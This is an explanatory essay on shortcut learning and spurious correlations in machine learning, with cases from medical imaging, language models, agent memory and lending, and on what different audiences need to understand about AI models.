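The buyer and the regulator can get good answers without anyone looking inside the network. The developer may have to look inside if simpler tests don't find the fault. The scientist may also have to look inside, to find something the model has learned without knowing in advance what it is.

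The last column covers each audience separately. The clinician can ignore most of the details of testing because the regulator and the buyer have examined them. If the hospital never checked the model on its own patients, she has much weaker grounds for acting on an alert, and she can't make up for the missing check while treating someone. Zhu and colleagues say that a group understands something collectively when its members know complementary things, can find and combine each other's expertise, and can keep doing so as people leave. A validation report therefore isn't enough if nobody on the ward can interpret it.

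Some entries in the table are open to dispute. People who think opacity itself undermines a clinician's grounds for trust would say the clinician needs to know more about the computation than the table lists. The patient's row lists what would answer her question, which may be more or less than the law entitles her to.

A single explanation for all six would probably fail most of them. The regulator's file could run to hundreds of pages, while a paragraph written for the patient would leave out everything the developer needs. Zhu and colleagues describe another conflict, in which a shared explanation helps an organisation coordinate but hides disagreements the public needs to hear about. People also move between rows. The doctor who reads an alert in the morning may sit on the purchasing committee in the afternoon, where she will need different evidence.

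### What users, builders and policymakers say they want

Smith and colleagues surveyed 250 end-users of generative AI tools, such as chatbots, along with 94 builders and 56 policymakers or policy advisers. They asked how well current transparency practices reflected each person's needs. Among end-users, 28% answered "very well", compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers.

End-users, builders and policymakers wanted much the same things. All three groups prioritized accurate outputs and the protection of personal data. When they rated the importance of 13 kinds of information, including sources, privacy policies and independent audits, each group's average was between 82 and 84 out of 100. They differed much more over what information they thought was available. On average, 47% of end-users who gave a definite answer said their AI tool provided a given kind of information, compared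 with 65% of builders and 60% of policymakers.

These figures measure what people had noticed, which may be less than what exists. Companies publish system cards, documents that describe how they built and tested a system and what its limits are. 29% of end-users had heard of or used them, compared with 73% of builders and 68% of policymakers. Of the 400 respondents, 121 couldn't say whether independent audits were available, and the availability figures exclude these people. Smith and colleagues think the pattern reflects builders' greater influence over what companies disclose and in what form. They accept that it could also arise partly because builders know where to look.

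The survey can't show how common these views are among all users, builders or policymakers. Smith and colleagues recruited 290 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 110 through their own professional networks. According to the main text, most of the builders came from Prolific, but according to an appendix, most came from the networks. Most of the policymakers came through personal contacts, and people who know researchers in this field may be unusually familiar with documents such as system cards. All the respondents spoke English, about two-thirds lived in the United States or South Africa, and only 12 lived in the poorest group of countries. Even with random sampling, a figure of 49% from 56 people could be off by about 13 percentage points in either direction. The difference between builders and policymakers therefore means very little, but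 sampling error is unlikely to explain the larger difference between end-users and builders.

Another part of the survey tested whether people's priorities changed with the task. Everyone first imagined asking a chatbot where the magnetic north pole is, and chose the three kinds of additional information they would find most useful. End-users then imagined asking about a headache that had lasted four hours, and the share who chose a statement of the system's limits rose from 12% to 44%. When builders imagined choosing a model for a product, the share who picked at least one item about how a company builds and oversees its system, such as an audit or details of the training data, rose from 56% to 77%. Policymakers showed no similar shift, but their task was to judge a chatbot's answer about transparency standards, as an ordinary user would.

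These results fit Suresh and co-authors' view that a person's role doesn't determine what the person needs to know. The headache result is less clear because the wording of the options also changed. The statement of limits recommended the system only for educational study support in the first scenario, but advised users to consult a medical professional in the second. Some people may have chosen the second statement because it gave better advice.

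People may also want information that wouldn't help them. Confidence labels, such as the survey's example of 96%, were among the largest unmet wants in all three groups. If answers with that label were right only 80% of the time, users who relied on it would check too few of them. In the first scenario, 74% of respondents chose an explanation, according to which the chatbot had reviewed several sources and selected the one with the strongest scientific consensus. They had no way to tell whether the explanation was faithful or just plausible. The survey didn't measure whether people judged answers more accurately after receiving the information they wanted. It partly answers Lipton's question about what people want, but doesn't answer his question about whether anyone can provide it.

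### When understanding is the goal

Most of the audiences in the table want to understand the kidney model so they can do something else, such as repair it or decide whether to buy it. Scientists often have practical purposes too, but understanding can also be their goal.

Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to soon produce solutions that physicists can no longer understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science". Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports his remarks from an excerpt of a book by the journalist Grace Huckins. Krenn's objection would apply even if every solution were correct, because he thinks the whole goal of physics is to understand things from first principles. He suggests that other tools, perhaps also based on AI, could break the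 solutions into manageable pieces.

*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), an earlier paper by Krenn and his co-authors, describes three ways that machines might contribute to understanding. A machine could act as a computational microscope, which reveals what researchers can't otherwise observe. It could be a source of inspiration, for example by producing a surprising result that a scientist then explains. It could also be an agent that understands things for itself, though the paper says no such machine existed yet. *Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research* (2023) reports that one of the earlier paper's conditions for such an agent is that it can transfer its understanding to a human expert. It adds that it is unclear whether a machine has to understand something itself to help people understand it.

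An experiment with chess players suggests that people can learn from a network that gives no explanations in words. Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, worked on interpreting neural networks before turning to the more modest aim of teaching people some of what the networks have learned. She borrowed the idea of a "zone of proximal development" from education, where it means the things a learner can do with help but not yet alone. Her example was AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that plays chess better than any human.

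*Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2023), an early version of the study, lists three possible reasons why AlphaZero plays so well: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people don't yet have. The researchers were interested in the last two, because a human player could learn little from AlphaZero if it won only by calculating more moves.

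In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues describe searching AlphaZero's internal numbers for chess concepts without deciding beforehand what these might be. They kept the concepts that were new to people and could be taught. To check that a concept could be taught, co-author Kim first tried teaching it to a weaker network, according to the Russian news site 72news.ru's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026). The team then turned each remaining concept into chess puzzles. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried some puzzles, studied examples with AlphaZero's solutions, and were better at solving the puzzles afterwards.

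Schut and colleagues call their study a preliminary proof of concept. It included only four players, so it is hard to know how much they improved by learning the concepts and how much by getting used to this kind of puzzle. Their comments suggested that they had grasped some of the ideas behind the moves, but Newsroom America reports that it was difficult to evaluate how fully they understood them. A grandmaster can benefit from recognising a good move without being able to state the principle behind it, but a physicist usually has to explain her method to other physicists. Science also has no obvious equivalent of a chess puzzle with a known solution.

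Some people doubt that science still needs this kind of understanding. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* describes a hypothetical case in which AI predictions lead to drugs that can reach the brain and to patterns of electrical stimulation that suppress seizures. It contrasts modern science with that of Galileo, whose patrons, the Medici, paid for a court philosopher rather than for better navigation tables. Today's taxpayers expect practical results from research, and they give the agencies that fund it far more than the roughly $200 million a year they give the US National Endowment for the Arts.

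This is a good argument about treatments, which can work without an explanation, as lithium does. But scientists also have to decide what to investigate next, and a list of correct predictions may not help them much. Zhu and colleagues cite a similar case in software, where a developer reported that understanding a program that AI was helping to write gave him ideas for improving it, even when he had less need to check the AI's work. Scientists who don't understand a successful prediction may also miss that it depends on a shortcut.

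Mathematics is a harder test, because software can check a fully formal proof line by line. Once the software has accepted a proof, a mathematician can't justify studying it on the grounds that she might find a mistake. In October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical manuscripts produced by AI. Zhu and colleagues report that the Association for Human Mathematics responded by calling for a "return to a vision of science that centers human understanding". Zhu and colleagues think such understanding is worth having for its own sake. They suggest that institutions could pay people to make AI's discoveries comprehensible even if this produced no new results, but they don't predict that any will.

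## How can a correct prediction rest on a spurious correlation?

A model's correct predictions don't guarantee that its next one will be correct, whereas a formal proof that software has accepted establishes the theorem in every case it covers. A model can correctly predict illness in thousands of patients by relying on something that happened to accompany the illness, such as the machine that scanned them, and then start to fail when the machine and the illness are no longer correlated. Counting the earlier successes doesn't reveal the problem, because those predictions were in fact correct.

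### Why training and testing favour shortcuts

Training reduces a model's errors regardless of why an input goes with an answer. In a collection of animal photographs, the outline of a horse and a copyright notice in the corner are both patterns of pixels. If the notice appears on most of the horse pictures and few others, relying on it lowers the error, so training will strengthen the weights that detect it.

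When several cues predict the label, neural networks also tend to use those that are easiest to fit, a simplicity bias that Delzer and Bender (2026) describe in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. A copyright notice is easier to fit than a horse because it looks much the same in every picture, while horses vary in colour and in the direction they face. Once a network has learned to find the notice, it makes few errors, so further training teaches it little about horses.

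A held-out test has the same weakness, because its horse pictures also carry the notice. So does the separate set of examples that developers usually keep for choosing between versions of a model. Delzer and Bender point out that a model relying on a shortcut can therefore score well at every stage, leading developers to overestimate how well it will do elsewhere. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums.

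### Two hospitals

An invented example shows how a shortcut can beat a medically sound rule. Hospital A has records of 500 sick and 500 well patients. It has a fixed scanner and a portable one, which staff wheel to the beds of people too ill to move. Hospital B has records of the same numbers of patients but uses whichever scanner is free.

| | Portable scanner | Fixed scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, sick | 450 | 50 |
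| Hospital A, well | 50 | 450 |
| Hospital B, sick | 250 | 250 |
| Hospital B, well | 250 | 250 |

At hospital A, the rule "portable means sick" is right about 450 sick patients and 450 well ones, or 90% of the total. A competing rule uses a true sign of the disease, which is visible in 85% of sick patients and absent in 85% of well ones, whichever scanner the staff use, so its accuracy is 85%. A developer who compared the rules on more patients from hospital A would get about the same results and choose the scanner rule.

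Giving the model both cues wouldn't help. Among hospital A's patients on the portable scanner who lack the sign, the expected numbers are 67.5 sick (15% of 450) and 42.5 well (85% of 50), so "sick" is the better guess. For patients on the fixed scanner who have the sign, the numbers are reversed, and "well" is the better guess. The most accurate yes-or-no rule therefore follows the scanner whenever the cues disagree. A larger sample from hospital A would only strengthen the evidence for this rule.

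At hospital B, the scanner rule is right about 250 sick patients and 250 well ones. Its accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin, while the true sign still scores 85%. With equal numbers of sick and well patients, the accuracy of the scanner rule is:

(p + 1 − q) / 2

Here p is the share of sick patients scanned on the portable scanner, and q is the share of well patients scanned on it. The rule is more accurate than the true sign only where p exceeds q by more than 0.7. The rule would be right only 10% of the time at a hospital where p was 0.1 and q was 0.9 because it used its portable scanner mainly for check-ups of healthy people in outlying villages.

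The shortcut also fails some patients at hospital A, where it is 90% accurate. It is wrong about all 100 people whose scanner doesn't match their health. It labels the 50 sick patients on the fixed scanner healthy, such as those strong enough to walk to it, and the 50 healthy patients on the portable scanner sick. The true sign would be right about roughly 85 of these 100, although it makes more mistakes overall.

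### Equally accurate models that diverge

In this example, avoiding the shortcut lowers accuracy at hospital A by five percentage points. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that models trained in the same way on the same data often fail in different ways, which suggests that not every shortcut works like this one. A training procedure is underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on a held-out test. Arbitrary details of training then determine which of these models the developers get.

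Their simplest illustration is a standard model of an epidemic. It has two unknowns: β, the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D, the number of days that person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at this rate:

growth rate = β − 1/D

Epidemiologists can estimate only the difference between β and 1/D from early case counts. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2 days. The two versions fit the early data equally well, but at the peak the first has about 30% of the population infected at once and the second less than 5%. More early case counts wouldn't show which version is right, so epidemiologists use other evidence, such as studies of how long patients carry the virus.

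Neural networks have far more adjustable numbers than this. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random weights from which the last stage of training began. The networks performed similarly on the standard test, but their scores varied more on photographs from a type of camera that was not in the training data. Some extra variation was expected by chance, because there were only 287 of these photographs, compared with 3,712 in the standard test. The researchers accounted for this and still found the difference unlikely to be due to chance. Two of the networks gave similarly reliable risk estimates for every familiar camera, but the reliability of their estimates clearly differed for the new one. A hospital with the new camera could not have used the standard test to decide which of the two to buy.

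Models whose weights people can read have the same problem. People who carry one genetic variant often carry its neighbours too, so a model can use any of several variants as a stand-in for the rest. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predicted pressure in the eye, each with a different choice of stand-ins. The models did about equally well on British people like those in the training data, but their results for people from other backgrounds varied widely. A model's performance on the British group barely predicted its performance on the other group, with a correlation of 0.135 (1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation). Reading every weight in these models would not show which variants affect the eye and which merely accompany those that do.

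The study also examined a network that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from hospital records. Doctors diagnose the condition from the level of creatinine in the blood. Most patients have this test in the morning as part of a large routine panel, but patients the staff are worried about have extra tests at other hours, often in smaller panels. The time of a test and the other tests run with it are therefore clues to what the staff already suspect. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of the network that had almost identical test scores. They then shifted the recorded times and deleted blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The scores fell and varied more between versions. Two versions that differed only in their random starting weights each changed many decisions, mostly about different patients. The researchers acknowledge that these changes were an imperfect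 test because kidney function itself varies over the day.

Underspecification is in one way a less serious problem than the conflict at hospital A, because if many models are equally accurate, a developer may be able to pick one that doesn't use the shortcut without losing accuracy. In a preliminary experiment, the kidney network did just as well on the held-out test after the researchers removed the time of day. Rudin relies on the same freedom to choose when she looks for a readable model in a Rashomon set. But the developer has to specify the desired behaviour and test for it, because nothing in the ordinary training procedure favours it.

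### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known shortcut in medicine came from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), the aim was for hospitals to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which would save money and spare low-risk patients the dangers of a hospital stay. One of the project's datasets covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% had died.

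Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they scored 0.86, on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1, while logistic regression, a kind of linear model, scored 0.77. The project also tested a less accurate system that produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors told the researchers that the pattern was probably real. They regarded asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, so these patients usually went straight to intensive care, and their treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that people with asthma probably also notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help earlier. Sending them home because a model predicted a low risk would have taken away the treatment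 that made their risk low.

The researchers didn't find the asthma rule inside the neural network, but inferred that a more accurate model trained on similar data must have learned it too. They could have fixed this fault, for example by retraining the network without asthma patients, but they didn't know what else it had learned. If pregnant women had also received especially vigorous care, the network might have rated them low-risk, and they could have been sent home. The team therefore rejected the network and used logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but the researchers could see the weight and change it.

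Their caution looks reasonable in the light of what they found two decades later. Caruana and colleagues applied a newer kind of readable model to the old data. It has this form:

log-odds of death = baseline + Σ f(one factor) + Σ f(two factors together)

Each f is a curve or chart that a doctor can inspect and redraw. On this dataset the model scored 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. It contained the asthma pattern and two others that the 1990s team had missed, rating patients with chronic lung disease and patients with a history of chest pain as safer than average. The researchers suspected that early and aggressive treatment explained these patterns too, but said that this needed investigation.

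London argues that this case has taught people the wrong lesson. The low predicted risk was correct as a forecast of who would die under the care that hospitals were then giving. He thinks such a forecast could even be useful, because it would pick out patients who still die at a high rate under standard treatment and might benefit from more. It was wrong only as an answer to another question, which the data couldn't answer. The two questions can be written as:

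P(death | asthma, usual care)
P(death | asthma, sent home)

A patient with asthma might have a 5% risk of death under usual care and a 25% risk if sent home. The records contain plenty of evidence about the first risk but almost none about the second, since hospitals rarely sent such patients home. London adds that the same problem applies to everybody in the data, because every patient's outcome depended partly on treatment that the records didn't describe. Correcting the weight for asthma still leaves the model predicting death under usual care for all the other patients. This is why he wants regulators to approve each model only for particular uses. He thinks a readable model may even be a hazard if it leads people to treat its associations as causes.

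Caruana had already agreed with much of this in 2017. He wrote that an insurer setting prices and reserves should use a model that accounts for the lower death rate of asthma patients, but a hospital deciding whom to admit should not. He and London disagree about how a hospital would discover that it had the wrong model. The asthma pattern would have improved the network's score on a held-out test using the old records. A trial in which the model's advice decided who went home would have exposed the problem, but possibly through the deaths of asthma patients. Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to vary patients' care just to obtain better data.

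London can answer that nobody needed to look inside the model. Anyone who asked what treatment the patients had received would have seen that the data couldn't show who was safe without it. This is a strong reply, since the flaw was that the data didn't fit the decision. But knowing in general that treatment distorts the records doesn't tell doctors which patients are in danger. The project's doctors knew how their hospitals treated asthma, yet as Caruana tells it, the researchers raised the matter with them only after a readable rule had appeared. The patterns for chest pain and lung disease went unnoticed for about twenty years, until another readable model showed them.

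### When a non-causal cue does no harm

Whether a correlation is spurious therefore depends on what people intend to do with the prediction. An insurer can rely on the link between asthma and survival if its customers will go on receiving intensive care, but a hospital can't use that link to decide whether to provide the care. A cue can also be useful without being a cause. Sailors can safely rely on a falling barometer to predict storms because the drop in air pressure that moves the needle also brings the bad weather, both at sea and in port.

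Relying on such a cue is harmless if it stays connected with the outcome for as long as people use the prediction, and if their decisions don't break that connection. Nigam Shah's model, which predicted death within 24 hours partly from a priest's visit, meets these conditions when doctors use it to decide whether to call the family. It would no longer meet them if the hospital began to send for the priest in response to its predictions. The kidney network's reliance on the timing of blood tests is a less certain case. D'Amour and colleagues say that whether it causes trouble depends on how stable the pattern is where the hospital uses the model. A new staff rota could change the pattern, and so could use of the model, if nurses ordered fewer extra tests for patients rated as safe.

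It also matters whether anyone will act on individual predictions. At hospital A, the scanner rule labels 500 patients as sick, 450 of them correctly and 50 wrongly. It also misses 50 sick patients, so the true number of sick patients is also 500. A manager could use the rule to decide how much medicine to order, provided the staff kept choosing scanners as before, but a doctor who used it to decide whom to treat would withhold medicine from 50 people who needed it. Even the manager would need to know that the rule depended on the scanner, so that she could stop using it when the hospital bought more portable ones.

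### Sentence patterns in language models

Language models can pick up shortcuts from accidental regularities in their training text, too. D'Amour and colleagues made 100 versions of an early language model, BERT, that scored how similar two sentences were. They checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to a sentence about a man than to one about a woman, and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these ratings and the actual proportion of women in each profession was 0.7 in some versions but only 0.3 in others. All the versions were about equally good at scoring similarity, so they didn't need the stereotype to do it well.

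*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) studies a less obvious cue, the grammatical pattern of a sentence. "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a name and another verb form. If geography questions in the training data often have this pattern, a model can learn to associate the pattern with geography and rely less on the meaning. When asked "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern but no meaning, a model still answered "France".

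To find out whether training produces this habit, they built a dataset of 21,606 examples from facts in Wikipedia. They gave each type of fact, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a book, its own sentence pattern, and kept the wording neutral so that only the grammar indicated the type. After further training on these examples, the largest model they tested, a version of the open model OLMo-2 with 13 billion weights, completed 94% of the facts correctly in the familiar pattern, but 40% when the facts were put into a pattern from another subject area. A model that had simply memorised that Paris goes with France should have done about as well in either pattern. Smaller versions showed similar drops.

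When Shaib and colleagues replaced key words with their opposites but kept the familiar pattern, the model still gave the original answer 93% of the time, the same rate as with synonyms. When they filled the pattern with random words, as in the question about Paris, the rate was only 13%. The Paris question is therefore an extreme case, and the results with opposites are better evidence that grammar can override meaning. The researchers planted the correlation on purpose, so the experiment shows that models can learn such a shortcut, but not how often they learn one from ordinary training data.

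Shaib and colleagues looked for the same shortcut in models that other organisations had trained. In one task, models judged whether short messages were positive, negative or neutral. When the researchers reworded the instructions with synonyms, OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 69% of the time with patterns they classed as familiar and 36% with the others. But they couldn't see the training data, so they classed a pattern as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with it. A model is likely to do worse on rewordings of instructions it has already failed to follow, whatever the reason for the failure. The researchers call the GPT-4o results speculative because they couldn't confirm that the model had been trained on the dataset the instructions came from. They didn't test reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

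### Shortcuts that agents store

A shortcut can also arise after training. Developers increasingly use language models as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, and give them a memory of notes from earlier tasks. Software searches this memory for notes relevant to the current task. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) examines what happens when those notes contain misleading associations. In one example, an agent does household chores in a simulation. When the task is to heat something, the software retrieves notes that mention the microwave, and going to the microwave is the right action. The agent may then learn to go there whenever a retrieved note contains the word "microwave", even if the task has nothing to do with heating.

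A mistaken association that an agent stores in memory remains available for every later task, whereas one made in an ordinary conversation disappears when the conversation ends. If the agent acts on the stored association, the record of that action also goes into memory and can later look like further evidence that the association is sound.

Choosing what to store can also create false associations. Suppose an agent saves a note whenever a task succeeded or was unusual. Every ordinary task in its memory will then be a success, because the agent never saved the ordinary failures. Ordinary tasks will seem from its notes to be more likely to succeed than unusual ones, even if both kinds fail equally often.

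*The Trap of Trajectory* compares four memory systems, each with three language models, on household chores, science experiments, long conversations and online shopping. With the model Qwen3.6-27B, adding the memory system AriGraph raised accuracy on ordinary household tasks from 51.9% to 86.2%. It also raised the rate of reasoning based on a spurious correlation from 7.3% to 77.4% in cases built around a correlation with a hidden common cause, such as a user's unrecorded preference. The software selects notes by their resemblance to the task, so if it is good at finding relevant notes, it is also good at finding misleading ones.

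The researchers designed these cases to trigger the problem, so the rates don't show how often agents go wrong in everyday use. An agent without a memory also has fewer misleading notes to follow, so adding one was almost bound to raise the rates somewhat. The researchers tried to fix the problem by removing whatever each stored entry shared with others written in the same situation, and by favouring notes whose relevance didn't depend on such shared features. With another model, Llama 4, and the same memory, this raised accuracy on the ordinary household tasks from 71.6% to 83.2% and reduced reliance on the hidden-cause associations from 61.8% to 42.5%.

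## Who is harmed when predictions rest on spurious correlations?

The damage from a spurious correlation depends on who relies on the prediction and what they do with it. An agent in a simulated kitchen that goes to the microwave unnecessarily wastes a few steps, but a model that relies on a shortcut to read X-rays could miss a patient's disease. A hospital may get thousands of false alarms from a new model, a doctor may misjudge one patient, and a researcher may announce a sign of disease that doesn't exist.

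### A hospital that adopts a model from elsewhere

Hospitals often have to judge a model by its results at other hospitals. The standard warning about this is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). Zech and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana to train and test neural networks that detect signs of pneumonia. They scored the networks on the usual measure, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen image with pneumonia above a randomly chosen image without it, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

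One network was trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images. For each test, the researchers set the network's alarm threshold low enough to catch about 95% of the pneumonia cases, then counted the false alarms.

| Test images | Score | Share of images without pneumonia that set off an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 | 29% |
| Mount Sinai alone | 0.805 | 55% |
| NIH alone | 0.733 | 77% |
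| Indiana | 0.815 | 77% |

The combined test gave a far better result than any single hospital would have seen. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images, so a network could do well on the combined test largely by recognising the hospital. Suppose a rule ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others came from NIH, so the rule ranks 73% of pairs correctly. In another 25% of pairs both images come from the same hospital, and the rule has to guess:

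0.73 + ½ × 0.25 ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule. A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. Technicians at each hospital used their own style of metal marker to show the left or right side of the body, but most other parts of the image also indicated the hospital.

To check that the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only where the pneumonia cases came from. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, it scored 0.899 on new images from those hospitals but 0.641 on images from Indiana. The shortcut would therefore let a developer advertise a higher score for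 a network that worked less well for a buyer in Indiana.

Models don't always perform worse at a new hospital. Networks trained on images from NIH alone or Mount Sinai alone did about as well in Indiana as on new images from their own hospital, though the Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. But a hospital can't avoid spurious correlations just by training a model on its own records. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error in 6,254 images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments had scanners from different manufacturers, which the researchers discovered only by going through the images by hand.

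### A doctor with one patient

A doctor often has to decide about one patient before anyone knows whether the model was right, even if the hospital can count false alarms over a month. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that accurately detected the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such networks to find out what the networks had learned.

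Their first dataset followed the earlier groups' method, combining 408 images of COVID-19 patients from scientific publications and websites with more than 112,000 images of other patients from the NIH. Anything that distinguished the two collections, such as the style of the left and right markers, therefore perfectly predicted the disease in this dataset. On X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, the network lost half of its predictive performance.

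DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the markers between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. The swap multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 by about a million (e^13.85) for the patient without the disease and divided them by about 280 (e^5.63) for the patient with it. This was only one pair of images, but at most 4 in 1,000 swaps of randomly chosen patches of the same size had as large an effect. A doctor who trusted the output would have been relying on a label that a technician had put beside the patient.

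Some shortcuts also work at other hospitals, so external validation can miss them. DeGrave and colleagues' networks could recognise a patient's sex from X-rays, both at the hospitals that supplied their training data and at others. If men were more likely than women to have COVID-19 in both groups of hospitals, a network could do better than chance in both by using sex as a cue. The researchers concluded that genuine signs of the disease accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance.

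A doctor already knows her patient's sex, so a prediction based on it may lead her to count the same evidence twice. Suppose she has taken a man's sex and symptoms into account and puts his chance of COVID-19 at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. She believes a positive result from the model triples the odds, so she raises her estimate to 3 to 4, or 43%. If the model was responding only to his sex, the result gave her no new evidence, and her estimate should have stayed at 20%.

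### Patients without the usual cue

A pneumothorax is a leak of air into the space around a lung, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on X-rays. Many X-rays labelled as pneumothorax therefore show a drain, and a network trained on them may learn to detect the drain instead of the leak. Zech and colleagues warned that such a network could miss a pneumothorax in people arriving at an emergency department, because they don't have a drain yet.

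Overall test results can hide a network's reliance on a spurious correlation. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients with a pneumothorax have a chest drain, and that a network detects 95% of those with a drain and 50% of those without. It finds 76 + 10 = 86 of the 100, but it would find only half in an emergency department where nobody has a drain yet. Testing it at another hospital wouldn't necessarily expose the fault, since doctors elsewhere use drains too. Someone has to think of testing it separately on untreated patients.

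Age can have the same effect. *RoentMod*, a study of shortcuts in chest X-ray models, gives the example of an enlarged heart, which is more common in older adults. A network that has learned to associate the condition with age may overlook it in a young patient. In both cases, the people most at risk are those who differ from most patients with the disease, and there may be too few of them to noticeably affect the model's average performance.

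### Applicants who learn the cue

People who want a loan or a job have a good reason to change whatever a model responds to, unlike patients, who have no reason to disguise an X-ray. Well-documented cases of applicants exploiting a model's spurious correlations are hard to find, perhaps because lenders and employers seldom publish their models' failures.

A lender's records show that people who apply in the morning repay more often. Of 1,000 applicants, 500 apply in the morning, and 90% of them would repay. The other 500 apply in the evening, and 70% would repay. The lender's model approves only the morning applicants, and 10% of its loans fail. Then a website reports that the lender approves morning applicants, and 400 of the evening applicants start applying in the morning without becoming more likely to repay. The model now approves 900 people, of whom 450 + 280 = 730 would repay, so 19%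 of the loans fail.

The lender's losses increase, and some applicants are harmed too. Another 100 people still apply in the evening because they haven't heard of the trick. The model refuses them all, although 70 would have repaid. A lender that relied on applicants' existing debts would be at less risk if applicants found out, because someone who pays off a debt to get approved usually does become better able to repay a new loan.

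Some applicants can't change the cue at all. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* (Zhu, Gou and colleagues, 2026), a review that also covers AI failures in other industries, cites a recruiting model at Amazon that reproduced the gender bias in its training data. An employer's past hiring decisions may predict whom it would hire again, but they are poor evidence of who would do the job well.

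### A researcher with a surprising prediction

A shortcut can also look like a scientific discovery. In December 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling published a deliberately absurd demonstration using knee X-rays. According to *Beer, beans, and medicine* (Witherspoon, 2025), they took more than 25,000 images of 4,789 patients from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a research archive with five clinical sites. They trained one network to predict which patients avoided beer and another to predict which avoided refried beans. The networks scored 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

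Neural networks predicted from knee X-rays whether people drank beer or ate refried beans, although a knee doesn't show what a person eats or drinks. The networks relied on differences between sites, such as the X-ray equipment and markers used at each one. These differences would help if, for example, people near one clinic ate fewer refried beans than people near another. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that the researchers tried to remove these cues but had only marginal success, because the networks learned others. A network could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

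Nobody would have presented the link between beans and knees as a real finding, but researchers have used the same archive for a prediction that sounds much more reasonable. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes a network trained on the knee X-rays of 2,877 people to predict how much pain they felt. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* calls the result remarkable and mentions it alongside networks that predict smoking and blood pressure from photographs of the retina.

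The pain result may well be real, since damage to a knee can hurt. But a high score alone doesn't distinguish it from the beer result. If one clinic's patients had more pain than another's, a network could use the clinic to predict pain, just as it did for beer. Researchers could check for this by comparing patients within the same clinic, or by testing the network on patients from a clinic it wasn't trained on. Better still, they could identify a physical sign in the knee that other doctors can find. Hill says that for such discoveries "the burden of proof just goes way up". If researchers skip these checks, other scientists may spend years on a false lead, and patients may eventually receive treatment based on it.

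### Do current imaging models still use shortcuts?

The networks in the pneumonia and COVID-19 studies are old by the field's standards. Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network that has already learned from many images, and adapt it to a particular disease. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) examined seven image networks, some old and some new. It applied 13 detection methods to the numbers that the networks produced for 2,000 chest X-rays, to check for traces of the patients' sex, age and race.

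They found such traces for every network, and again in X-rays from a second institution. But the evidence was mixed. Three of the methods gave a positive result every time, even on artificial data with nothing to find. Of the other ten, three to five detected sex in the first set of X-rays, and two or three in the second.

Even a clear trace of a cue inside a model wouldn't show that the model uses it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that information about a scanner, a hospital or a patient's background can be present in a network without affecting its predictions. To find out whether a cue matters, researchers have to change it while leaving the signs of disease alone, and see whether the prediction changes. DeGrave and colleagues did something close to this when they swapped the markers.

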